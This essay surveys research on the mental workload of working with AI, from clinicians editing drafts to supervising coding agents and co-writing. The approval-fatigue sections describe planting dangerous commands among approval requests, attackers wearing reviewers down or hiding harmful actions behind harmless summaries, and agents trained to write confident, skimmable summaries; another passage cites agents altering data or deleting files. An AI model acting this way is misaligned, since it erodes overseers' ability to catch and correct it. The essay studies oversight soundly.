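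The gains hold up in commercial work, but they vary a lot. Terribile (2024), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, analysed 90 million words translated by 879 linguists and found that post-editing was usually but not always faster. The number of changes a translator made didn't correlate strongly with speed, so an agency that pays by the amount of editing will underpay someone who spends ten minutes confirming that a contract clause is already correct.

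### Lighter work that takes just as long

The hospital studies mostly didn't find the time savings seen in translation, but reported burden fell even where time stayed the same. Garcia and colleagues suggest that editing may be less taxing than writing, even if it takes as long. Writing a reply means deciding what to say, finding words a patient will understand and getting the tone right, all at once. With a draft, a doctor can deal with one sentence at a time. A Stanford clinician said the drafts helped with "'translation' cognitive work that I hadn't ever realized I was doing".

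AI drafts don't necessarily save doctors time, because doctors read the draft as well as the message, read drafts they don't use, and send longer replies than they would have written themselves. Replacing four intense minutes with four easier ones lowers the NASA-TLX score without saving time. The doctor may be much less tired by the end of the day, which is still a benefit.

It is still hard to believe that editing alone caused such a large fall at Stanford. The average clinician used a draft 8.6 times in five weeks, or fewer than two a week, which seems too few to lower the burden of a whole job by 14 points. The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the drafts from that of other changes that summer. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and the knowledge of being studied may have improved the scores.

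A lower workload score also doesn't show that people checked the drafts, since skipping the check is less work. Asking reviewers how many errors they found doesn't solve the problem, because they can report only the errors they noticed. In the trial by Lukac and colleagues, doctors said they noticed clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", but a doctor who signed every note without reading it would have reported no inaccuracies and a very light workload. Gong and colleagues found that none of the 21 studies they examined used a validated instrument to measure the burden of checking or automation bias.

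*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) measured how often doctors missed errors in AI drafts. Twenty practising primary care doctors answered messages in a simulated inbox with AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. On average the doctors missed about two-thirds of these errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Yet most said the drafts were safe and reduced their cognitive workload. The simulation was small and put no real patients at risk, and doctors may be more careful in their own clinics, or less careful when they are busy.

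## Delegating: AI agents carry out whole tasks

An analyst who delegates the monthly report to an AI agent still has work to do, but it comes in short pieces with waiting in between. Each piece makes a different demand on her:

| Step | What the analyst does | Where the load comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Choose | Decides whether the agent should do the report | Comparing her own ability with the agent's |
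| Specify | Writes the assignment | Foreseeing choices she would normally make along the way |
| Wait | Watches the agent, or does something else | Boredom if she watches, remembering to come back if she doesn't |
| Answer | Settles a question or approves an action | Interruption, and recalling a task she isn't doing herself |
| Judge | Reads and checks the result | Working out how the agent arrived at it |
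| Resume | Goes back to her own work | Finding her place again |

### Choosing what to hand over

To delegate well, people have to know which tasks the AI does better than they do, and they often misjudge their own ability. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) had people classify images together with an AI that was better at it than they were. In one arrangement, the AI kept the images it was confident about and passed the rest to a person. The two together did better than the AI alone, even if the person was a weak classifier. In the other arrangement, people chose which images to pass to the AI, and they didn't benefit from delegating.

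The participants kept the images they felt sure about and passed the others to the AI. This rule was sensible, but it failed because their confidence was a poor predictor of their accuracy. Fügener and colleagues say the participants lacked metaknowledge, or knowing what one knows. Distrust of the AI doesn't explain the result, since the participants seemed to appreciate its help.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can reduce accuracy. An analyst and an AI have to answer 100 questions about a client's sales, half about customers and half about seasonal patterns. The analyst gets 90% of the customer questions right and 50% of the seasonal ones. The AI gets 70% of the customer questions right and 90% of the seasonal ones.

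| Who answers what | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The analyst answers everything | 70 |
| The AI answers everything | 80 |
| She keeps the customer questions and passes on the seasonal ones | 90 |
| She passes on a random half | 75 |
| She keeps the seasonal questions and passes on the customer ones | 60 |

Unless she knows that seasonal patterns are her weakness, she would do better to let the AI answer everything. She can't discover this weakness by trying harder, because misreading a seasonal pattern feels the same as reading it correctly. She would probably need to see some of her answers marked.

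Delegating was easier for the AI than for people. An image classifier produces a probability with each answer, which the AI could use to decide what to pass on without knowing anything about the person. An agent that writes a sales report has no equally simple measure of confidence. The experiment is therefore better evidence of people's weakness as delegators than of the strength of current agents.

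In practice, people often use other criteria to decide what to delegate. In a study using 2025 data, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that its engineers preferred to delegate tasks that were easy to check, low-stakes or boring. They could fully hand over only 0–20% of their work, though newer models have long since overtaken the ones they used. An engineer can usually tell in advance whether a test will show that code works, so ease of checking is a more practical criterion than a comparison of abilities. Boredom is a more doubtful criterion, and some engineers worried about losing skills they no longer used.

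### When the AI calls on the person

If AI delegates better than people do, it could also run the whole task and ask the person for help. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this, described in *Human Tool*. The AI splits the task into steps and calls on the person much as it would call on a search engine. It does so when a step needs an ability it lacks (such as creative judgement), information that only the person has, or the person's authorisation.

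Thirty-two people tested the system. Half planned trips and half outlined stories. Each person did two similar 15-minute tasks, one with the AI in charge and one with an ordinary chat assistant that used the same model and tools. People got better results with the AI in charge. They also reported less workload when planning trips, which was the kind of task in this experiment where AI has the advantage.

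The lower workload is plausible. If an agent is writing the sales report and finds that a shop closed mid-month, it can ask the analyst whether the client wants that shop in the totals. She answers one narrow question and doesn't have to keep track of everything else.

But the participants had nothing else to do, so the AI's requests didn't interrupt them. An analyst working on another client's report would have to stop, recall the report the AI was asking about, answer, and then find her place again. The experiment also can't separate the effect of being led by an AI from the effect of being asked good questions, which an assistant could do without taking charge. And the AI learned what each person was good at from a questionnaire they had filled in the day before, so anyone who lacked metaknowledge, an accurate sense of their own abilities, would have misinformed it.

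Tang and colleagues stress that calling a person a tool doesn't reduce their authority or responsibility. That may be true formally, but the analyst who answers five narrow questions knows less about the report than if she had planned it, and the client will still hold her responsible for it.

### Writing the assignment

When the analyst writes a report herself, she can leave most decisions until she reaches them. If she notices online orders in the sales records, for example, she can decide then whether to count them. If she delegates the report, she has to think of online orders beforehand or accept whatever the agent does with them. Making these decisions is intrinsic load, and when she delegates she has to take it on all at once, before she has seen any figures.

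In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied the risks of delegating to AI agents in a computational biology laboratory. A person who gives an agent a goal also lets it decide how to pursue that goal, and its actions can diverge from the goal. The agent may then alter data, delete files or misallocate resources.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how people and agents divide decisions in about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people with Claude Code, a tool for delegating programming and other computer work to an agent. An AI read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and judged who had made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. A typical session had about four turns, and the agent took around ten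 actions after each instruction.

People who knew their subject got more work out of each instruction:

| | Sessions rated novice | Sessions rated expert |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions per instruction | 5 | 12 |
| Words the agent wrote per instruction | 600 | 3,200 |

The rating measured expertise in the subject of the task, which needn't be programming. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if they told the agent exactly which rules a set of accounts had to follow. The AI could verify success, for example from passing tests, in 15% of novice sessions and 28–33% of sessions with users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5–7% of the others.

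These figures fit Weiss's advice to delegate only what one can already put into words. They probably overstate the effect of expertise, though, because the AI judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent or the reverse, and a user whose session went badly may have looked like a novice. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone later used the work.

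### Waiting for the result

Many waits are too short for an analyst to get far with other work. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki of another Anthropic study, the median turn in Claude Code took about 45 seconds in early 2026, while the longest turns lasted more than 45 minutes. During a 45-second wait, she either watches the screen or looks at her phone. During a long run she can do other work, but she has to remember to come back to the agent.

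People are bad at monitoring a machine that usually works, and watching an AI agent through a long run is that kind of monitoring. It is also harder than watching an instrument panel. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a supervisor would have to follow the agent's reasoning, its plans, its choice of tools, its instructions to those tools, its exchanges with other agents and its output. All of this appears faster than people can read it.

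If the analyst looks away, she loses situation awareness. Twenty minutes later the agent asks whether to use the revised figures for March. She didn't know there were revised figures, and she doesn't know why the agent needs them or what it has already done with the old ones. She can say yes in a second, but she may need to read for ten minutes to answer well.

Passi and Singh distinguish between monitoring an agent in real time, steering it, and auditing its work afterwards. An analyst who only audits can do other work while the agent runs, but she can't correct its mistakes early.

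### How many agents one person can supervise

While one agent works, the analyst could start another. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who studied people in charge of several robots in the early 2000s, worked out a limit:

agents per person = unattended time ÷ attention time + 1

Unattended time is how long an agent can work usefully before it needs the person. Attention time is how long the person then spends on it. If each agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, one person can manage at most five agents (20 ÷ 5 + 1). While the first agent works, the person can attend to the other four for 5 minutes each. If each agent needs 10 minutes of attention, the limit falls to three (20 ÷ 10 + 1).

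The formula leaves out the time the analyst spends switching between agents. Before she can help an agent, she has to remember which client it is working for and what she asked it to do. The agent waits while she does this, so the switching time should be added to the attention time.

| Unattended (minutes) | Attention | Switching | Agents per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
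| 20 | 5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 60 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Five minutes of switching between agents reduces the number a person can supervise as much as doubling the attention each agent needs. Five agents working on the same client's report may therefore be easier to supervise than three working for different clients.

Even the corrected number is a maximum. She can reach it only if the agents need her one after another at convenient intervals, but three may finish at once and none for the next quarter of an hour. Running that many also leaves her no time for anything else. Ignoring the time lost to switching, an agent that works for 20 minutes and then needs her for 5 takes up a fifth of her time, so she can run at most two if she wants to keep half the day for her own work.

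On the other hand, an idle agent matters less than an idle robot, because a finished sales report can wait, while an unattended drone may crash. The analyst can go over the limit if she doesn't mind some of her agents sitting idle.

The formula also doesn't measure how carefully she checks, and her attention time is partly her choice. If she spends 2 minutes checking each result instead of 5, the limit rises from five agents to eleven. A manager who counts agents would see her productivity double without seeing that she had stopped opening the sales records. Better agents don't remove the temptation to check less, because although they work alone for longer, they also come back with more for her to read.

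### Agents waiting for people at Anthropic

The fullest data on people who supervise many agents come from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of its own staff that the company published in October. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person.

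Each of the analyst's agents works unattended for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of her attention. For her agents to wait 80% of the time, she would have to run 20 of them. She would take 100 minutes to get round them all, and each would work for 20 of those. Anthropic's employees weren't necessarily that overloaded, because a session also waits while its owner is in a meeting or has gone home. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If it doesn't matter, the 80% isn't a problem in itself.

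The amount of output is more worrying. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long each employee would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department:

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
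| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Reading everything their AI agents write would take non-technical employees about half their working week on average, and it would take an engineer more than the 168 hours in a week. Nobody needs to read all of it, since much of what an agent writes along the way is of no lasting interest. But checking the output takes even longer than reading it. People have to leave most of it unread, so they need some way to choose which parts to look at.

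Employees have responded by managing agents and building tools to keep track of them, which Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' Claude sessions, and infrastructure teams had the highest share at 29%. Its share of the working day may differ. Hochstein mentions employees who wrote specifications for groups of agents, gave agents performance reviews, had one agent check another's output, or used one agent to sort the requests that came from the others.

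Engineers have to sort the agents' requests because the agents don't show which ones are urgent. One engineer compared them to children who sound equally alarmed whether they want a juice box opened or have cut a finger. The engineer has to interrupt their own work to find out which kind of request it is. Hochstein connects this with an older argument in automation research that a machine can be a good team member only if it has some idea of what the people around it are doing.

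The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. The company's growth explains part of this, but the increase was still 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone. Perhaps deciding what to build takes more discussion when building is faster.

Engineers also made about five times as many additions to the company's code per person as in December 2025, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that the adopters added far more code afterwards. Engineers deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people. This is mildly reassuring, but some code may stay in place only because nobody has looked at it.

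All of this is one company's data about its own product. Anthropic sells Claude, its staff get new models early, and one employee described constant pressure to "use Claude for everything". The study also notes that the engineers chose when to adopt agents, so early adopters may have been about to write more code anyway. The claim that human attention is now the bottleneck is convenient for a company that makes agents, since it implies the agents are good enough. The reading times are harder to dispute because they come from simple arithmetic on the length of the output. The burden isn't unique to Anthropic, since workers in the 6,000-person survey spent 6.4 hours a week making AI usable. Few companies work like this yet, but many of the 58 in Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) had begun reorganising roles around AI.

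### Tired supervisors

Bedard, Kropp and colleagues surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers for *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), which defines "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's cognitive capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it. People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk, and some of them were known as high performers.

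According to Particle.news' *Harvard Study Finds 'AI Brain Fry' Affecting 14% of Heavy AI Users*, workers whose AI needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. They felt more productive with up to three AI tools and less productive with more than three. The similarity between this threshold and the results of the agents-per-person formula is probably a coincidence, because a tool that someone opens once a day takes much less attention than an agent that reports back every 20 minutes.

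ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* reports rates of 26% in marketing, 19% in human resources, 18% in software development and about 9% among managers and leaders. Managers may cope better because they already know how to supervise work they haven't done themselves, or they may oversee fewer agents. The survey results fit either explanation.

The survey also cannot show that overseeing AI causes the fatigue. People with several agents may have had more demanding jobs to begin with, and to report "brain fry" they have to decide for themselves that AI is to blame. The single yes-or-no question also counts someone who had one bad afternoon the same as someone who is exhausted every day. Still, the result about several agents is what one would expect, given the mental effort of switching between them.

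### Work that expands to fill the saved time

A tired supervisor could run fewer agents. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, found that people tend to do the opposite. In *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), they describe an American technology company with about 200 employees. They studied it from April to December 2025, observing on site two days a week and interviewing about forty people, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*

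Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school reports that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. Willison (2026) quotes a passage about people who wrote code by hand while an AI generated another version, ran several agents at once, or returned to tasks they had long put off because AI could "handle them" in the background. These people felt they had a partner. Willison, a programmer, recognised the pattern in his own work and calls the productivity boost exhausting.

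Delegation makes it much easier to start a task than to finish one. Suppose the analyst spends 20 minutes specifying and judging a delegated report that would have taken her 60 minutes to write. She then chooses to delegate two analyses she has been meaning to do. When the agents finish, each analysis needs 20 minutes of her attention, which uses up the 40 minutes she saved. The analyses may be valuable, but she now has three results to judge instead of one.

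Ranganathan and Ye studied one company in an industry that was unusually keen on AI, without a comparison group, so some of the extra work may have had causes other than AI. But they observed workers for eight months, which makes their account more reliable than workers' estimates of their own hours. Their account also suggests why saving time on single tasks doesn't necessarily make people less busy.

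### Approval fatigue

Many agents stop and ask for approval before they do something that could cause harm, such as running a command or changing a file. Each request interrupts the person, who over time stops reviewing the requests closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

Approval requests encourage this because approving takes a second and reading may take a minute. If the analyst refuses, work on her own report stops. She wants the work finished and is also supposed to prevent accidents, and Mitchell and colleagues see this double role as one of the main difficulties. The requests are also nearly always harmless, so careful reading almost never finds a problem.

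Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone proves little, since most of the commands were probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Plans come less often than permission requests, and they concern what the user wants done, which the user understands better than the wording of a command.

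Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one ordinary approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The rarity of dangerous commands may have contributed to the misses along with fatigue, because each tester saw only one among many harmless ones.

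The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. They may have been more careless as a result, as drivers may be in simulators. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, since it was replacing these requests with an automatic check. But low stakes don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5% within a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

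As people gain experience with Claude Code, they let the agent act without asking more often, but they also interrupt it more. According to The Decoder, new users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after about 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupt in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners. Users who approve every action rarely need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next request. As Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes, those who let the agent run have to step in when something looks wrong.

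This looks like a reasonable way to use limited attention, and it may be better than approving everything automatically, but the data don't show that it is safer. Experienced users set harder tasks, which give them more occasions to interrupt, and nobody counted the times they should have interrupted and didn't.

### Asking less often

Asking a person to approve more of an agent's actions can make the agent less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests and reads them all with one who gets three hundred and by the end is approving them without reading. The second reviewer formally provides more oversight but lets more unsafe actions through.

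Suppose an agent takes 300 actions, 6 of them dangerous (these numbers are invented). If it asks the analyst to approve all 300 and she catches 10% of the dangerous ones, she stops 0.6 on average. If an automatic filter instead picks out 20 actions for her to read carefully, including 5 of the dangerous ones, and she catches 80% of those, she stops 4. She never sees the sixth, which may feel worse than approving it by mistake, but she stops far more dangerous actions overall. She also has more reason to read each request, because one in four is dangerous instead of one in fifty.

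The filter stops as many dangerous actions as asking her about everything, even if it passes her an average of only 0.75 of the 6. But this depends on her being more careful with 20 requests than with 300. If she still catches only 10% of the dangerous actions she sees, she stops an average of 0.5, slightly fewer than she would without the filter.

Anthropic went further and replaced most approval requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. It made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic benefits when its agents run longer without interruption, but its data isn't the only support for reducing requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that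 Perplexity, which also makes agents, named approval fatigue as a core weakness too. It also describes work at Google DeepMind on attackers who might deliberately wear a reviewer down with requests, or hide a harmful action behind a harmless summary.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that long use of AI weakens the attention, judgement and job knowledge that supervisors need, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". A better agent gives its supervisor less practice, which leaves them less prepared for its rare failures. Having a human approve an agent's actions therefore doesn't make the agent safe unless developers and employers also support that human's thinking.

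They suspect that training could make this worse. Developers often use people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well. A tired supervisor approves whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, so an agent trained on those approvals may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries. These summaries make the next supervisor less careful, and that supervisor's approvals then go into the next round of training.

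Two of their remedies would reduce the number of requests. With bounded autonomy, the supervisor decides in advance what the agent may do without asking. With batch review, the agent finishes a sensible unit of work and then shows all its changes together. The analyst could let her agent read the sales records and write a draft, but require approval before it emails the client or alters a record. She would then review one complete draft and give perhaps two approvals, instead of answering sixty questions about opening files. Batch review comes after the agent has acted, so it suits only work she can undo, which rules out emails to the client.

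Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, often while following a plan with many steps. This fairly describes approving actions one by one. It applies less to batch review, the remedy they propose, which makes adaptation more likely because the analyst again evaluates a finished document.

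Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but reply that a tired person may not read them, and that no interface can shorten a shift or give a job to someone who understands the work. A further objection is that AI will become trustworthy enough to need no oversight. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that laws and safety rules require oversight now.

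The short-term part of Mitchell and colleagues' argument has good support, including the finding that testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. There is less evidence that supervising agents does lasting damage to people's abilities, and for this they rely mostly on research into other uses of AI and automation, and on workers' own accounts. A tester who is careless after fifty requests may be careful again the next morning, in which case breaks and fewer requests would help. But if months of supervising agents erode a person's knowledge of the work, rest won't restore it. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and don't show it happening in any agent now in use.

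## Co-writing: person and AI take turns on the same text

When the analyst co-writes the monthly report, she goes through a short cycle many times:

1. She plans the next passage, for example an explanation of why the northern shops did badly.
2. She prompts the AI, either with an instruction or by starting a sentence for it to continue.
3. She reads the suggestion and judges whether it is true and useful.
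4. She accepts it, changes it, rejects it or asks for another.
5. She fits it to the rest of the report.

The work of fitting a suggestion into the report is easy to overlook, because a suggestion can be good on its own and still make the report worse. If the AI writes that sales fell because of a new competitor, but two paragraphs earlier the analyst wrote that they fell because a promotion ended, she has to decide which explanation is right or explain how both can be.

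A co-writer checks one passage at a time and knows what it is for because she planned it, whereas a reviewer does most of her checking at the end and has to reconstruct the argument. The co-writer has her own explanation in mind when she reads the AI's, rather like the radiologists who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice. This protects her only partly, since she can still anchor on a suggestion and plan the next passage around it.

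The drawback is that she is always breaking off. To write, she keeps the next few sentences in mind. To judge a suggestion she has to drop them, read, perhaps open the sales records, and then remember where she was going. How often this happens depends on how much the AI writes at each turn. Suppose the report has 60 sentences in 12 paragraphs, and each turn costs her 30 seconds to write a prompt and find her place again, on top of the checking:

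| The AI writes | Turns | Time spent on prompts and finding her place | Text that can build on an error before she sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence at a time | 60 | 30 minutes | One sentence |
| One paragraph at a time | 12 | 6 minutes | One paragraph |
| The whole report | 1 | 30 seconds | The whole report |

With these numbers, writing a paragraph per turn looks like a sensible compromise. Longer turns make more sense if the AI is rarely wrong, but if it writes a whole report in one turn, the person is reviewing the text rather than co-writing it.

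Few people seem to co-write from beginning to end. *Co-Writing with AI* (Bodei, Brumby and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 students at British universities and interviewed 12 postgraduates. Most used AI in only some of the five stages of an essay (finding ideas, finding sources, planning, drafting and reviewing). Some used it early to understand the subject, some used it late to improve the text, and others used it at various points to keep making progress. A student who uses AI only to find ideas still has to write every sentence, so two people who say they "write with AI" may have very different workloads.

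### Help before the draft and help after it

An experiment by Li, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, tested whether it matters when the help arrives. Counterspeech means replying to objectionable or misleading posts in order to dispute them. The experiment's 550 participants each answered two posts that were sceptical of COVID-19 vaccines, one citing statistics and one telling a personal story. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four ways of working:

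- They wrote alone.
- They wrote a draft alone, and then an AI could rewrite it.
- They co-wrote without guidance, using a chat assistant that they had to prompt in their own words.
- They co-wrote with guidance, using four buttons. One gave a hint, and the others made the draft more substantial, clearer or more vivid.

The guided writers repeated the cycle several times even for a short comment. Their 220 sessions produced 926 versions, about four for each reply of roughly 76 words. In 86% of the sessions they asked for a hint or for more substance, so they mostly wanted help with what to say.

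Afterwards the participants rated their own replies on seven-point scales:

| | Effective | Reflects my genuine tone | Reflects my genuine thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing alone | 5.69 | 6.28 | 6.35 |
| AI rewrites a finished draft | 6.16 | 5.74 | 6.18 |
| Guided co-writing | 6.07 | 5.77 | 6.24 |
| Unguided co-writing | 5.98 | 5.83 | 5.91 |

With every kind of AI help, people thought their replies were more effective but sounded less like them. Compared with people writing alone, only the unguided co-writers felt that their replies reflected their thoughts significantly less.

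The participants also rated how much mental activity the writing took, how hard they had to work and how stressed or discouraged they felt, in questions very similar to those of NASA-TLX. Li and colleagues pooled the two co-writing groups and found that co-writing lowered cognitive burden by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale and emotional burden by 0.48, compared with writing alone. Both effects are small, and the effect on cognitive burden only just reached statistical significance. Letting the AI rewrite a finished draft made no significant difference to either burden.

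Li and colleagues had expected this, because the AI helped only after people had done the hard work of finding, ordering and wording an argument. The drafts support this explanation. People in the rewriting group knew that an AI would help them later and could have written only a few notes, but their drafts averaged 55 words, about as long as the 56-word replies of people who had no AI. The AI then expanded the drafts to 91 words on average and raised the number of factual claims from 2.5 to 4.0.

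An analyst who struggles to get started would therefore get more relief from help with outlining than with polishing. If she worries about losing her own view of the figures, she can write first and have the AI improve the draft. In this experiment, that took about as much effort as writing alone, and people who worked this way were at least as pleased with their text as those who co-wrote with the AI.

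Li and colleagues compared the burden of each kind of help with that of writing alone, but didn't compare co-writing directly with rewriting. One result was significant and the other wasn't, which doesn't prove that co-writing and rewriting differ in burden. The writers also rated the quality of their own replies, and may have been impressed by longer, more fluent text. Extra factual claims make a reply better only if they are true, and they give a careful writer more to check. People who thought their replies were effective were more willing to post them, but willingness to post didn't differ among the four groups.

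### More messages and fewer edits

The assistants in that experiment waited until somebody asked for help. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) studied an AI partner that could also act unasked. They gave 2,234 people 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report in a shared workspace with a chat window. They randomly paired 1,258 participants with an AI agent and the other 976 with each other. The agent could send messages, edit the text, and choose or generate images, but it couldn't submit an advertisement. The software prompted it every ten seconds to decide whether to act, so the text could change while the person was still thinking about it.

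People who worked with an AI agent submitted about 5.8 advertisements each, 50% more than the 3.8 per person in human pairs. A human pair made about 7.6 in total, so one person with an agent produced roughly three-quarters as much as two people, with half the human labour. Human pairs also had to agree before they could submit anything, which probably slowed them down. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, and a person who did might also have made 5.8 advertisements. The result is therefore better evidence that an agent can partly replace a colleague than that it makes a person faster.

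A separate group of 1,168 people rated the quality of the text in the human-AI advertisements 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the quality of the images 0.14 points lower. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times, and the two kinds performed about equally well. The texts that people wrote with the agent were more alike, which is a drawback for a company that wants a varied campaign. The agent ran on GPT-4o in October 2024, so a current model might well do better with images.

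People who worked with an AI agent sent 56% more messages than those with a human partner and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. Their messages were more often about the task and less often small talk, encouragement or apologies. The agent contributed 58% of the text, while a human partner contributed half on average.

People had moved from typing to instructing, but the 73% figure exaggerates how much less they thought about the wording, because Ju and Aral counted each text input, roughly a keystroke, as an edit. If the analyst types "Sales fell because the promotion ended", she makes dozens of edits. If she tells the agent to write that, she makes none and sends one message, although she has made the same decision. The experiment didn't measure workload, so it can't show whether instructing was easier.

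Ju and Aral's experiment shows how co-writing can drift towards delegation. After people praised the agent's work, its share of the text rose by 6.6 percentage points within a few minutes. Praise between two people had no such effect. People who left more of the text to the agent got better ratings for the text, but they submitted fewer advertisements and their texts were more alike. Ju and Aral suggest that heavy delegators may have been less engaged in general. Because people chose how much to leave to the agent, the experiment can't show whether delegation itself or lower engagement explains these results.

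### Three habits among consultants

Most experiments tell people how to use the AI. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, describe one that didn't. They gave 244 consultants a complex business problem and access to GPT-4. Each consultant had to recommend a brand and write a memo to persuade the chief executive. The researchers analysed nearly 5,000 exchanges with the AI and found three habits, which differed in who decided what to do next and who decided how to do it:

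| Habit | Share of consultants | Who decided what to do | Who decided how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI at every step ("cyborgs") | 60% | The consultant | Largely the AI |
| Used AI for selected parts ("centaurs") | 14% | The consultant | The consultant |
| Handed over nearly everything ("self-automators") | 27% | The AI | The AI |

The cyborgs co-wrote with the AI. They split the problem into pieces, gave the AI roles to play, pointed out contradictions and argued with its answers. The centaurs did the analysis themselves and used the AI to learn about an unfamiliar industry, look up methods or improve text they had already written. The self-automators supplied the data and instructions, then accepted the result with few or no changes. This amounts to delegation, and they did it even though they knew someone would evaluate their performance.

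The centaurs recommended the right brand most often, and both they and the cyborgs wrote more persuasive memos than the self-automators. The cyborgs' lower accuracy is surprising because they engaged actively with the AI. Some of them asked the AI to check its own answer, and its confident defense of a wrong recommendation convinced them. Asking the AI again isn't an independent test, so they would have done better to go back to the data, as the centaurs did.

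The consultants chose their own habits, so the results don't show that everyone should work like a centaur. Those who trusted themselves with the analysis may have been better at it to begin with, and there were only about 34 of them (14% of 244). The consultants also used GPT-4, which is far behind current models. If an AI nearly always picked the right brand, the self-automators might be as accurate as anyone else, though they would still know less about why the answer was right.

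Candelon and colleagues also point out that when employers measure AI use by how much of its text people accept, a cyborg who argues with the AI for an hour and accepts the final version can look the same as a self-automator who accepts the first one. Employers would need a record of the whole exchange to tell them apart.

### Remembering and owning the text

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, tested whether people who write with AI remember sentences from their essays, as people who choose every sentence themselves usually do. They randomly assigned 54 people from universities around Boston, mostly students, to three groups of 18. One group used ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) as its only source, one used a search engine but no AI, and one used no tools. Each person wrote three essays in separate sessions, with 20 minutes for each, on questions such as whether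 people should always think before they speak. Participants wore an EEG headset while writing. Afterwards, an interviewer asked them to quote a sentence from the essay and say how much of the essay was theirs.

| Out of 18 people in each group | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted correctly, session 1 | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| Quoted correctly, session 2 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Quoted correctly, session 3 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
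| Claimed full ownership, session 1 | 9 | 6 | 16 |
| Claimed full ownership, session 3 | 12 | 17 | 18 |

By the second session, people expected the question, and 14 of the 18 ChatGPT users could answer it, so they could remember their essays when they had a reason to. The zero in the top row, which news reports often repeated, suggests that people remembered sentences as a side effect of writing without ChatGPT but not of writing with it.

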